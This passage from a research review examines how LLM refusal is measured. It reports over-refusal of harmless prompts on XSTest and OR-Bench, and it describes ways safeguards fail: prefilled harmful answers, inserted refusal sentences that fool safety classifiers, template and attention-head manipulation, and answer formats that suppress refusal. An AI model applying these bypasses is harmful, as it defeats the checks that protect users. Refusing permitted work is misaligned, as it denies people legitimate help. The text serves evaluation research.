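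Inaction also complicates these results. Under the neutral prompt, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. But it made no tool calls at all in 74% of runs, and in runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude leads mainly because it avoids tools. This may be too harsh, because agents often refuse by not calling a tool, so excluding those runs also excludes refusals. Measuring how often a model calls tools for harmless requests would help distinguish refusal from general tool avoidance. Gupta and colleagues report that Command R 7B called a tool for 11% of harmful requests, but also for only 40% of harmless ones, compared with 83% of harmless ones for Llama 3.1 70B. Part of Command R 7B's apparent caution is therefore a general tendency not to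 use tools.

### Conditioned divergence and its baseline

Once the prompts match and the ability is there, one can calculate the conditioned divergence:

D = (requests refused in the source setting and answered unsafely in the target setting) / (requests refused in the source setting).

Suppose a model gets 200 harmful requests and refuses 150 in chat. With tools, it makes an unsafe call on 45 of those 150, so D is 45/150, or 30%.

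Gupta and colleagues claim that a low refusal rate can't inflate D, but this is true only if the model either always or never refuses a given request. Real refusals are partly random. If a model refuses each request with probability 0.3, it will answer 70% of the requests it refused once when asked again in the same setting, so D would be 70% even though the setting hadn't changed. This is regression to the mean, which occurs because some of the requests selected for a single refusal were refused by chance.

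The control repeats the source run and computes the same share, B, with the repeat in place of the target run. Suppose the model always refuses 100 of the 200 requests and refuses the other 100 half the time. The first run gives about 150 refusals, 50 of them for requests the model refuses only half the time. In a second chat run, the model answers about 25 of those 50, so B is 25/150, or 17%. The divergence caused by the tools is then 30% − 17%, or 13 percentage points.

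Subtraction works for a simple reason. Let rᵢ be the chance that the model refuses request i in the source setting, aᵢ the chance that it answers it unsafely there, and uᵢ the chance that it answers unsafely in the target setting. On average, with sums over all requests,

D − B = Σ rᵢ(uᵢ − aᵢ) / Σ rᵢ.

This is the average rise in the chance of an unsafe answer, with more weight on requests that the model usually refuses. It is zero if the setting makes no difference.

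Even without a second run, we can limit B, the expected baseline, to at most one minus the refusal rate, because aᵢ is at most 1 − rᵢ. By this very cautious standard, only one of Gupta and colleagues' five models clearly exceeds what chance could produce. That model is Qwen3 14B, with a divergence of 52% and a chat refusal rate of 75%. The true baselines are probably much lower, because models refuse many harmful requests almost every time.

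Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gives an idea of how random refusal is. Four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful prompts five times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is). Between 18% and 28% of prompts changed label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) at least once. Across the five runs at temperature 0, which should be nearly deterministic, 5% to 12% changed, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. These figures overstate B, because they count any change over many runs and some of the changes are the judge's errors. They also depend heavily on the topic. In a closer look at Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of copyright prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, but none of the self-harm prompts were.

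The second source run should use the same temperature and judge as the first. Ideally, it should also use a paraphrase, because a new setting usually changes the wording slightly, which can also flip a borderline refusal. "Unsafe" also has to mean the same thing in both settings, which is straightforward for translations but awkward for tools, because a forbidden tool call has no exact equivalent in chat.

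### Errors by the automatic judge

Most studies use a language model as a judge to label answers as refusals. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals that it labels as refusals, and its specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly labels as something else. The observed refusal rate mixes real refusals with false ones:

observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true).

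Solving for the true rate gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With an observed rate of 45%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, the true rate is 0.35/0.85, or about 41%. Statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from human-labelled answers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation.

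A four-point error is tolerable if it is the same in every setting, but it is a much bigger problem when the judge is less accurate in one language. In these invented cases, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90 in English. The model refuses 80% of harmful English requests, and the judge measures 78%.

- **A gap from nothing.** The model also refuses 80% in Swahili, but the judge misses many Swahili refusals and its sensitivity there is 0.70. It reports 58%, a gap of 20 points where none exists. Correcting the Swahili figure with the English error rates gives 56%, which is no better.
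- **A hidden gap.** The model refuses only 60% in Swahili, but the judge labels half of all other answers as refusals, perhaps because many are garbled. With a sensitivity of 0.95, it reports 77%, and a 20-point gap shrinks to one.

Published checks give reason to worry about this, though less for refusal than for vaguer labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that agreement on refusal was relatively high and stable across languages, at least for requests about violence, while agreement on cultural sensitivity was weak. For Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, *IndicSafeEval* (2026) found similar levels of agreement between judge and humans on whether answers were safe, with kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.81 and 0.84.

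Results for languages with less web text are less reassuring. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* reports that GPT-4o marked 46.6% of a sample of Igbo answers as harmful when it scored them in Igbo, and 57.1% when it scored the same answers machine-translated into English. Either GPT-4o overlooks harm in Igbo or the translation adds some, and there is no way to tell which because no native speakers labeled the answers.

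Many studies don't report enough to make the correction. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews studies whose evidence for the judge comes from English or pools several languages. *IndicSafe* (2026), for example, reports an overall kappa of about 0.64 from a bilingual human audit of its judge across 12 languages. Even a kappa for each language would not be enough, because it doesn't show whether the judge misses refusals or labels other responses as refusals. Agreement between two judges is even weaker evidence. Gupta and colleagues checked Claude Opus 5's labels against those of Claude Fable 5 and found 97.4% agreement, but two models from the same developer may well make the same mistakes.

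The correction needs enough human labels in each language. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the formula to comparisons of peer reviews, estimated a sensitivity of 0.87 from 70 examples, with a margin of error of about eight points either way. Its confidence intervals include this uncertainty, because the researchers redrew the sensitivity and specificity each time they resampled the data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1. With values of 0.70 and 0.60, each point of error in the observed rate becomes more than three points in the corrected one. The paper also notes that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes that the judge errs in the same way on all of them.

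For tool calls, a program can check the action directly, without a judge, but it can also make mistakes. Cartagena and Teixeira's program flagged 3.8% of harmless control runs as forbidden, and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. Most errors in their search for refusal phrases were missed refusals, and an English phrase list would miss nearly every refusal in Swahili.

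## Testing for surface cues by varying wording and harm separately

In ordinary test sets, harmful requests usually contain alarming words, such as the name of a weapon or drug, and harmless requests usually don't. A model that detects harm would therefore score about the same as one that responds only to alarming words. To tell them apart, researchers need requests in which harm and the suspected cue vary independently. The cue can be an alarming word, a familiar way of phrasing a request, or a token from the chat template (the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the model's).

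### The two-by-two design

The experimenter writes four groups of requests, all in the source setting. Suppose a model refuses them at these invented rates:

| | With the cue | Without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95% | 50% |
| Harmless | 40% | 2% |

Write R₁₁ for the refusal rate with both harm and the cue, R₁₀ with harm only, R₀₁ with the cue only, and R₀₀ with neither. Then

effect of harm = [(R₁₁ − R₀₁) + (R₁₀ − R₀₀)] / 2 = (55 + 48) / 2 = 51.5 points

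effect of the cue = [(R₁₁ − R₁₀) + (R₀₁ − R₀₀)] / 2 = (45 + 38) / 2 = 41.5 points

interaction = (R₁₁ − R₁₀) − (R₀₁ − R₀₀) = 45 − 38 = 7 points.

This model responds to both the cue and the harm. If it responded only to the cue, the two rates in each column would be equal and the effect of harm would be zero. If it responded only to harm, the effect of the cue would be zero.

The interaction measures how much more the cue matters when the request is harmful. Seven points is too small to interpret, because with 200 separate requests in each group, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points either way. An interaction can also appear just because the results are expressed as percentages. In the earlier threshold example (a threshold of 6 and a standard deviation of 2), these four rates correspond to average scores of 9.3, 6.0, 5.5 and 1.9. The cue adds 3.3 to the average score of harmful requests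 and 3.6 to that of harmless ones, which is nearly the same amount.

For the chat template, the main result is the interaction between the template and harm. Every harmless chat request also contains the template, and the model answers nearly all of them, so the template can't trigger refusal by itself and can only help harmful content trigger it. For example, a model might refuse 95% of harmful requests with the template and 50% without it, but 2% of harmless requests either way. The interaction would then be 45 percentage points, but testing only harmless requests would show no effect of the template.

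### Predicting the target setting

If the target setting removes the cue and nothing else about it matters, the model should refuse at the rates in the column without the cue, which are 50% for harmful requests and 2% for harmless ones.

Suppose it refuses only 30% of the harmful ones. The total fall is 65 points, of which losing the cue accounts for 45. The other 20 need another cause, such as a weaker harm signal in Swahili. (With 200 requests per group, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 10 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.)

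A rate above 50% may mean that some cues survived translation. For example, the model may have learned to react to the Swahili word for a bomb as well as the English one. If a share q of the translated requests still has a working cue, the predicted rate is q × 95% + (1 − q) × 50%, or 59% when q is 0.2. The experimenter has to estimate q separately, because otherwise the formula can fit any result between 50% and 95%. The value of q depends partly on whether the translation is literal or adapted to local usage.

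Even if the refusal rates match exactly at 50%, the match could be a coincidence, so individual requests are worth comparing. If only the cue matters, the model should refuse the same requests in the target setting as in English without the cue. The conditioned divergence between those two runs should be no higher than the baseline from repeating the cue-free English run. If the model instead refused a random half of the requests in Swahili, the overall rate would match, but the divergence would be about 50%.

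### Putting the cue back

The reverse test adds the cue, an alarming word, to prompts in the target setting. If its absence caused the gap, refusal should rise from 50% to about 95% for harmful requests and from 2% to about 40% for harmless ones.

The harmless requests matter because an added word can also help the model understand the request. If refusal returns only for harmful requests, the word may have clarified what the request was about, which points to weak recognition of harm in the target setting. Template tokens are an exception, because for them the cue explanation predicts that refusal will return only for harmful requests. If adding the cue changes nothing, either the cue wasn't the cause or it doesn't work in the new setting, as an English word might not in the middle of a Swahili sentence.

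This test needs a control, because any out-of-place English word could make a model refuse. One version of the prompt should contain the alarming word and another a neutral word in the same position, so that the difference in refusals between them measures the alarming word's effect. It also helps to put the word where it adds no information about the request. For example, "bomb" could appear in an opening remark about a film, since putting it inside a vague request for instructions would make the request clearer.

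### Harmless requests with alarming words

*XSTest* and a larger successor include harmless requests that contain alarming words. The harmful and harmless questions in *XSTest* share most of these words, so comparing their refusal rates measures the effect of harm when the cue is present. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully refused 99.5% of the harmful questions and 38% of the harmless ones, a difference of 61.5 points. For GPT-4 the rates were 97.5% and 6.4%, a difference of 91 points. A model that only matched words would have refused both sets equally often, so even Llama 2 was doing more than matching words.

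Llama 2's mistakes varied widely by type of question. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions that placed violence in an explicitly harmless context, such as a video game. Röttger and colleagues note that it mostly recognised the context but still refused. Without the system prompt, full refusals across all 250 harmless questions fell to 14%, so a two-by-two test has to use the same system prompt in all four groups.

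By 2024, Llama 3 70B answered nearly all of these questions. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder set of 80,000 safe prompts. Mixtral 8×7B, a lightly restricted model, wrote harmful requests and reworded each into five safe ones that other models might still refuse. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. Refusal rates on this subset ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1, with GPT-4o at 6.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 43.8%.

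Across the 32 models tested, those that refused more safe prompts also tended to refuse more toxic ones (rank correlation 0.89). A high false refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on surface cues, because a model with a low refusal threshold will refuse more borderline prompts of both kinds, whether it responds to words or to harm. The prompts also have no matched versions in neutral wording, so the results can't show how much of the refusal comes from the words.

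Some of the "safe" prompts may also be harmful. When checked against expert labels, the voting models had labeled 16% of toxic prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if 10% of prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% of those that passed would be toxic. That would be about 1,450 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard subset. They estimate that less than 10% were toxic before the vote, so the true number is probably smaller, but selecting prompts that several models refused could raise the share that are toxic.

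Newer models can still fail *XSTest* after fresh safety training. In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained three open reasoning models from 2025 (two smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3 4B). The models refused 0%, 0% and 8% of the harmless *XSTest* questions before ordinary supervised fine-tuning on safety data, and 56%, 43% and 41% afterward. Comparing each model with itself gives stronger evidence that safety training caused the false refusals than comparing different models could.

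### The refusal-cue shortcut in safety classifiers

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of model, the safety classifier, which reads a request and a finished answer and judges whether the answer is harmful. Unlike Röttger and colleagues, these researchers could check the training data. In one public training set, WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests had the label "unharmful". A classifier trained on this data could learn to treat any answer with a refusal phrase as safe, whatever else it contains.

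Feng and colleagues took harmful answers and inserted a sentence such as "I cannot fulfill your request", leaving the harmful content unchanged. As controls, they inserted other sentences in the same place, including "The capital of France is Paris." They counted how many of 282 harmful answers changed from a verdict of harmful to unharmful with at least one of three refusal sentences, and how many did so with at least one of three controls.

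| Classifier | Training data | Flipped by a refusal sentence | Flipped by a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Refusals always labelled unharmful | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | Refusals almost always labelled unharmful | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Refusals almost always labelled unharmful | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | More varied safe answers | 5.6% | 5.3% |

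WildGuard initially caught only 67.4% of the harmful answers, so a refusal sentence reversed more than half of its correct verdicts. More complete refusals had a larger effect. "I cannot" flipped 4.6% of WildGuard's verdicts, "I cannot fulfill your request" flipped 21.4%, and adding an apology before that sentence raised the figure to 37.7%. The fragment "fulfill your request" flipped none.

Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each classifier responsible for the flips. They kept the weights fixed and learned an on-off switch for each attention head and neuron (small components within a layer). They trained the switches so that the components left on would reproduce the classifier's normal verdicts and those switched off would reproduce the mistaken ones. Across seven classifiers, switching off the selected components cut the average flip rate from 16.4% to 3.4%. The F1 score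 for detecting harm, which reflects both missed harms and false alarms, fell only from 75.3% to 75.0%. They learned the switches with the refusal sentence at the start of the answer, but flips also fell when it came in the middle or at the end.

This suggests that the shortcut is partly separate from ordinary harm detection. A lower flip rate alone would not have shown this, because a classifier that rarely detects harm has few correct verdicts left to flip. When Feng and colleagues switched off only neurons in WildGuard, flips fell to zero, but F1 also dropped from 75.9% to 41.6%.

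The study is good evidence that a model can learn a cue when training labels tie that cue to safety, although the classifiers differ in more than their training data. It is weaker evidence about how chat models refuse, because here the cue is in the answer and makes the classifier more permissive. The finding also matters for scoring, since a classifier with this weakness could count as safe an answer that refuses and then complies.

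### Safety tied to the chat template

*Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that safety decisions depend too heavily on the template tokens between the user's request and the model's answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so these tokens can carry information about the whole request just before the answer begins.

Leong and colleagues tested six open chat models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests of equal length. They first measured attention, the weight that the model gives to earlier tokens, at the last position before the answer. For harmful requests, a sizeable group of attention heads moved weight from the request to the template. They then patched activations from each harmless request into the run of its harmful partner and calculated

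indirect effect = P(comply | harmful request, patched) − P(comply | harmful request).

Patching activations from the template raised the probability of complying much more than patching activations from the request. In another experiment, changes at the template positions alone made the models comply with harmful requests whose wording had not changed.

These results help locate the decision, but they don't show that the template is a surface cue. The template tokens may be where the model represents a sound judgement of harm. The pairs also matched only in length, so the harmful requests probably contained more alarming words. Testing the template as a cue in the two-by-two design means removing it while leaving the request unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues also did in their work on internal signals.

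Liu and colleagues made this comparison for harmful requests. After ordinary fine-tuning, removing the template lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 12.8, 7.6 and 15.8 points in their three models. Before fine-tuning, removing it made almost no difference in the two DeepSeek distillations but already lowered the share by 13.8 points in Qwen3 4B. They scored answers with an earlier version of Llama Guard than the one in the table above, and it may have made the models look safer than they were by counting answers that refuse and then comply as safe.

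They also tried to remove each kind of cue separately. One remedy added harmless requests that contained words associated with refusal. The other trained the model to give the same safe answer when it could not attend to the template. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Added training | False refusals on *XSTest*, fine-tuning | Loss without template, fine-tuning | False refusals on *XSTest*, reinforcement learning | Loss without template, reinforcement learning |
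|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 12.8 points | 70% | 6.5 points |
| Harmless requests with alarming words | 34% | 14.4 points | 24% | 12.9 points |
| Same answer without the template | 53% | 4.8 points | 65% | 2.6 points |
| Both | 39% | 3.6 points | 29% | 3.6 points |

Each remedy mostly fixed the problem it targeted and left the other in place. Under reinforcement learning, weakening the word cue even doubled the loss from removing the template. A model can therefore pass a test for alarming words and still rely on the template. The false refusal figures need some caution because, with the template present, the fine-tuned model with both remedies also gave safe answers to only 86.1% of harmful requests, down from 90.2%.

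Two other papers suggest that the effect of safety training can depend on the prompt format. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026), after one method of restoring safety to Llama 2, the attack success rate was 3.1% when attacker and defender used the same chat template and 46.3% when the defender used a raw format instead. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), training models to imitate another model's harmless answers weakened refusal faster and further when the training used the chat template, perhaps because it overwrote a link between the template and refusal.

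### When rewording changes more than the cue

Harmful requests without the cue are the most important group and the hardest to write. Golchin and Wetter's claim that models answer most such requests depends on the new wording being as harmful as the old. For example, "How do I build a pipe bomb?" can easily become a bland question about pressure in metal tubes, which a model ought to answer.

If rewording also makes some requests harmless, the cue's effect looks larger than it is. Suppose a fifth of the reworded harmful requests in the invented example have become harmless, and the model refuses 2% of those. The observed refusal rate of 50% then implies that the model refuses 62% of the requests that are still harmful. Removing the cue therefore lowers refusal of harmful requests by 33 points, rather than the apparent 45.

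The main check is a blind harm rating. Raters see the two versions separately, in random order and without knowing which one is reworded, and judge how much harm a full answer would do. Before seeing any refusals, the experimenter drops pairs whose ratings differ by more than a preset margin. Harmless pairs need the same check, since adding an alarming word can make an innocent request ambiguous.

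A language model used as the rater may react to the same cues. It would then rate the neutral version as less harmful, and the experimenter would discard the pairs that could reveal the problem. Human raters may also react to the wording. It therefore helps to have a model with little safety training answer both versions and to check whether the answers give the same help. Cui and colleagues used a similar check when they suspected that their voting models were overreacting to keywords. They had a lightly restricted model answer the flagged prompts and kept the prompts whose answers the voting models judged safe.

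Rewording a request to remove an alarming word also changes its length, its fluency and how common its phrasing is. To control for this, experimenters can write a second paraphrase that changes about as much of the sentence but keeps the word. If refusal falls equally with both paraphrases, the paraphrasing caused the drop, not the missing word.

Finally, a prompt without the suspected cue may contain another one. In the invented example, the 48-point effect of harm without the cue could come partly from a phrase that nobody varied. One way to search for candidates is Liu and colleagues' method of replacing each word of a refused request with a neutral token and measuring how much the probability of refusal changes. Masking "bomb" removes the harm as well as the word, so a large change doesn't prove that the word is a surface cue. Each candidate still needs the two-by-two test, in both harmless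 and harmful requests.

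## Testing for shallow alignment by position in the answer

Token-shallow alignment is a claim about the answer, so testing it means measuring how much safety training changed the model at each point in an answer. Changing the wording of a request can show what triggers refusal, but it doesn't measure those changes.

### Measuring divergence token by token

The measurement requires the weights of both the safety-trained model and its base model. Both models score the same fixed text instead of generating their own, so any difference in the scores comes from the models themselves.

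1. Collect harmful requests, each with a fixed harmful answer.
2. Give both models a request and the first k − 1 tokens of its answer.
3. Record the probabilities that each model assigns to every possible next token, and compute the KL divergence between the two distributions.
4. Repeat for every k, average over the requests, and plot the average against k.

For a request x with fixed answer y, the value at position k is

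D(k) = KL( P_trained(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ P_base(· | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ).

Suppose that at the first position the trained model gives "I" a probability of 0.96 and the base model gives it 0.10. If we treat all other tokens as one, the divergence is 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.10) + 0.04 × ln(0.04/0.90), or about 2.05. If at position 20 the trained model gives the most likely token 0.50 and the base model gives it 0.45, the divergence is only 0.005.

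Qi and colleagues made this measurement with 330 harmful requests and answers from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found the early peak described above in both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. The trained models' behaviour also agreed with the measurement. As the researchers supplied longer beginnings of the harmful answers, the models' rate of harmful completions rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

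Harmful answers are a better choice of fixed text than the trained model's own answers, because a deeply aligned model should differ from its base throughout a harmful answer. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), an earlier comparison of this kind, scored the trained model's own answers. If those answers are refusals, an early peak is almost guaranteed, because a base model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, this tendency explains why training changes later tokens so little, since the base model already predicts them well and there is little error left to correct.

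An early peak in divergence can still mislead unless the experimenter also measures divergence on harmless requests. *SAVeR²* (2026) includes this control for a reasoning model trained to be safe at every depth, and reports high, sustained divergence on safety data and low divergence on general data. The peak may also reflect a single stock phrase. In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), Gu, Wang and colleagues found that all of Llama 2 7B's refusals of harmful queries began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the effect of a token from the effect of its position by taking the average divergence wherever the token appears and subtracting the average divergence for those positions.

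KL divergence also has no sign, so it can't show whether training made the harmful text less likely. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) instead uses a signed measure, the log-probability of each harmful token before alignment minus its log-probability afterwards. Between positions 20 and 100, this averaged 3.3 after baseline training and 9.0 after the paper's own method. If the logarithms are natural, 3.3 means a typical harmful token became about 27 times less likely. Even the baseline training therefore affected tokens well past the opening, so experimenters have to measure how far into the answer alignment extends separately for each model.

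### Why a restored refusal opening proves little

Qi and colleagues also gave the base models the first words of a refusal and let them continue. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma 7B. With "I apologize" alone, the rate was about 14% in both. The safety-trained versions gave no harmful answers with either opening. The base and safety-trained models therefore differed by about two percentage points at most with the longer opening, so that test can barely detect whether a model has had safety training.

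*ShallowDefend* reports a similar result for a model that writes down a decision before it replies. When the researchers set the decision to "refuse" in 104 test conversations, every reply was safe, even from models that had received only the instructions and not the paper's training. (These were ordinary chat models, so they had been through some safety training already.)

Restoring a refusal opening in Swahili gives little evidence about the cause of the failure, because models generally tend to finish a refusal that has begun. Giving the base model the same opening shows the size of this effect. Suppose the opening cuts harmful answers from 55% to 5% in the trained model and from 80% to 7% in the base model. Nearly all of the improvement then comes from this general tendency.

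### Comparing the source and target profiles

Measuring the whole profile in both settings is more informative. The interpretations below follow from how the explanations are defined and are not published findings.

When the models can use tools, the experimenter has to set the answer's format first, for example by supplying the marker that introduces a written reply or a tool call, and count positions from there. Otherwise, the divergence at the first position is the same for both formats, because neither model has received any of the fixed answer yet. Setting the format first lets the experimenter score written replies and tool calls separately, with the tools present in both cases.

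The table gives invented values for excess divergence, which is the divergence on harmful requests minus the divergence on harmless requests in the same setting and format. Each cell gives the average over the first five tokens, then the average over later tokens.

| Chat, written answer | Tools present, written answer | Tools present, tool call | What the pattern suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1 | Mismatched generalisation |
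| 3.0, 0.1 | 2.8, 0.1 | 0.2, 0.1 | Token-shallow alignment |
| 3.0, 1.5 | 2.8, 1.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | Mismatched generalisation, confined to tool calls |

If the excess is near zero at every position in the answer when tools are present, safety training has had no effect on harmful requests in that setting. This result points to mismatched generalisation, but can't distinguish the recognition version from the action version.

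If the early peak is still present in written answers but missing from tool calls, the model would still refuse in writing, and the tool format bypasses the refusal. If later tokens in chat show almost no excess, training acted only on the opening, as in token-shallow alignment, though poor coverage of tool calls may also have contributed. A large excess in those tokens means that training also changed written answers well past the opening but did not extend to tool calls.

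Testing for surface cues requires the four groups of requests from the two-by-two design. If a cue triggers refusal, harmless requests that contain it should show the early peak, and harmful requests without it should not. For harmless requests, the fixed answer is an ordinary helpful one, and the comparison is with harmless requests that lack the cue. Restoring the cue in the target setting should bring back the peak. This test is also needed before attributing a flat profile to mismatched generalisation, because a target setting that removes the cue would flatten the profile too.

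Token positions also don't line up across languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that non-English scripts need more tokens. A refusal phrase that takes four tokens in English might take fifteen in Khmer, so a peak over the first five tokens would cover the whole phrase in English but only a third of it in Khmer. The same paper reports that whether a model refuses is usually settled in the first sentences. Comparing the total divergence in each sentence is therefore fairer than comparing divergence at the same token positions.

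The choice of reference model also matters, because a pretrained-only model may handle tool formats poorly and would then differ from the trained model on every tool call, harmful or not. Subtracting the harmless profile removes some of this difference. A better reference would be a model with the same chat and tool training but no refusals, though developers rarely release one.

### The nearest published comparison

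No published study appears to compare these profiles between a source and a target setting for languages, images or tools. The closest, *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026), changes the answer format and looks at the model's layers instead of positions in the answer. The researchers took questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from a multiple-choice benchmark, removed the options to make open-ended versions, and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on both versions.

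The models refused a substantial share of the open-ended questions. When the questions included four answer options, the most likely next token was almost always one of the four letters rather than the start of a refusal, even for questions that a model usually refused in open-ended form. The model was about as accurate on those questions as on ones it never refused, so its knowledge was intact.

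To see what happened inside the models before they produced the first token, Epifantsev and colleagues used a tuned lens, which translates the activations at each layer into a prediction of the next token. On open-ended questions, the probability of "I", which they used as a proxy for refusal, rose gradually from about layer 11 and reached higher values for questions that the model usually refused. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of "I" stayed near zero at every layer, while the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18 in Llama and between layers 22 and 25 in Qwen.

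If the multiple-choice format had only blocked a refusal that had already formed, the model's activations should still have shown signs of it, but Llama's showed few. For questions that Llama usually refused, the cosine similarity between its activations and a refusal direction, built from refused and answered prompts, was 0.11 to 0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03. The instruction to answer with a letter caused the drop, wherever it stood in the prompt. This looks more like a refusal that never formed than one that the format blocked, which counts somewhat against the purely shallow account. Qwen's results were in the same direction but much noisier.

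A further experiment suggests that choosing a letter competes with refusing. Switching off the ten attention heads that most promoted the answer letters in Llama lowered the probability of the correct letter from 0.77 to about 0.65 and raised that of "I" from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers barely changed either probability, so this comparison doesn't control for the probability freed when the letter became less likely. Some of that probability would go to "I" in any case, since many answers that aren't refusals begin with that word.

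The two formats also differ in more than the opening. Picking a letter reveals less information than writing an explanation, so the multiple-choice version may be less harmful. Because the researchers read only the first token of the multiple-choice answers, they couldn't see whether a model would name a letter and then decline to explain it. Measuring the later tokens, position by position, would show whether this happens.

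### Recovering a safety signal late in an answer

A model may still recognize harm late in an answer, even when there is little divergence there. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested this by giving models the beginning of a harmful answer. After 25 tokens of it, refusal rates on one benchmark dropped from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models. Claude Sonnet 4 was more robust but still refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens.

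The researchers then inserted the assistant's opening template tokens into the middle of the answer. In most well-aligned models, refusal rates returned to above 95%, even after long harmful passages. A linear probe on the activations at the inserted tokens distinguished harmful from harmless conversations with over 99.5% accuracy. Probes on the last ordinary token did consistently worse. DeepSeek models refused less reliably after the insertion, but the probe still worked on them.

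The tendency to refuse seems to be tied to the start of a turn, and a model can return to it much later. To test transfer, an experimenter can let a model begin an unsafe answer in Swahili, then insert the template tokens that mark the start of a turn and see whether it refuses. If it still doesn't refuse, the problem probably arises before the answer begins.

A refusal is harder to interpret because the model has by then read part of a harmful answer, which may be much better evidence of harm than the request was. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations of harmful and harmless conversations overlapped right after the prompt and separated as the answer grew longer. (Many of the harmful prompts were adversarial, which would increase the early overlap.) A late refusal therefore doesn't show that the model recognised the harm when it began to answer. The experiment also needs the same insertion in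 harmless Swahili answers of the same length, because the interruption itself might cause refusals.

*ShallowDefend* found that training can move the divergence as well as deepen it. The paper compared each trained model with an untrained copy under the same instructions. The divergence peaked near where the trained model usually writes its decision, then faded. But the comparison used a fixed text, the ordinary answer of a model without those instructions, which contained no assessment or decision. The match between the peak and the decision's usual position is therefore suggestive at best.

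Changing the decision gives firmer evidence. When the researchers set it to "comply", the untrained copies became much less safe, but the trained models stayed far safer. Training had therefore also changed the reply after the decision, even though the divergence fades there. How far this protection extended varied by model. When the researchers set the decision to "refuse" and then supplied the beginning of a harmful reply, the trained Llama model gradually became less safe, while the trained Qwen3 model was soon little safer than its untrained copy. A fading divergence is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the answer is unprotected and needs a behavioural check like this one.

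Position is less informative in diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over many passes instead of writing from left to right. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) reports that in at least 96% of one such model's unsafe answers, a refusal token was the top candidate for at least one of the first 16 positions before another token replaced it. For these models, the experimenter would have to plot divergence against both pass and position.

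### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a chain of thought before answering, so the visible answer may begin hundreds of tokens after the request. Research on these models mostly tracks a refusal signal through the reasoning, and the reported point of collapse varies between studies.

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose, stayed steady for most of the reasoning, and dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Ablating about 3% of the attention heads, chosen because they lowered the score, brought the rate of harmful answers below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also reduced the drop and led to more refusals.

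The probe could have learned to detect harm instead of refusal, because its training examples were refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones. The steady stretch would then show only that the model still represents the request as harmful while it reasons. The results therefore don't quite support the common interpretation that a model intends to refuse and then changes course. Training the probe on harmful requests alone, some refused and some answered, would remove the ambiguity.

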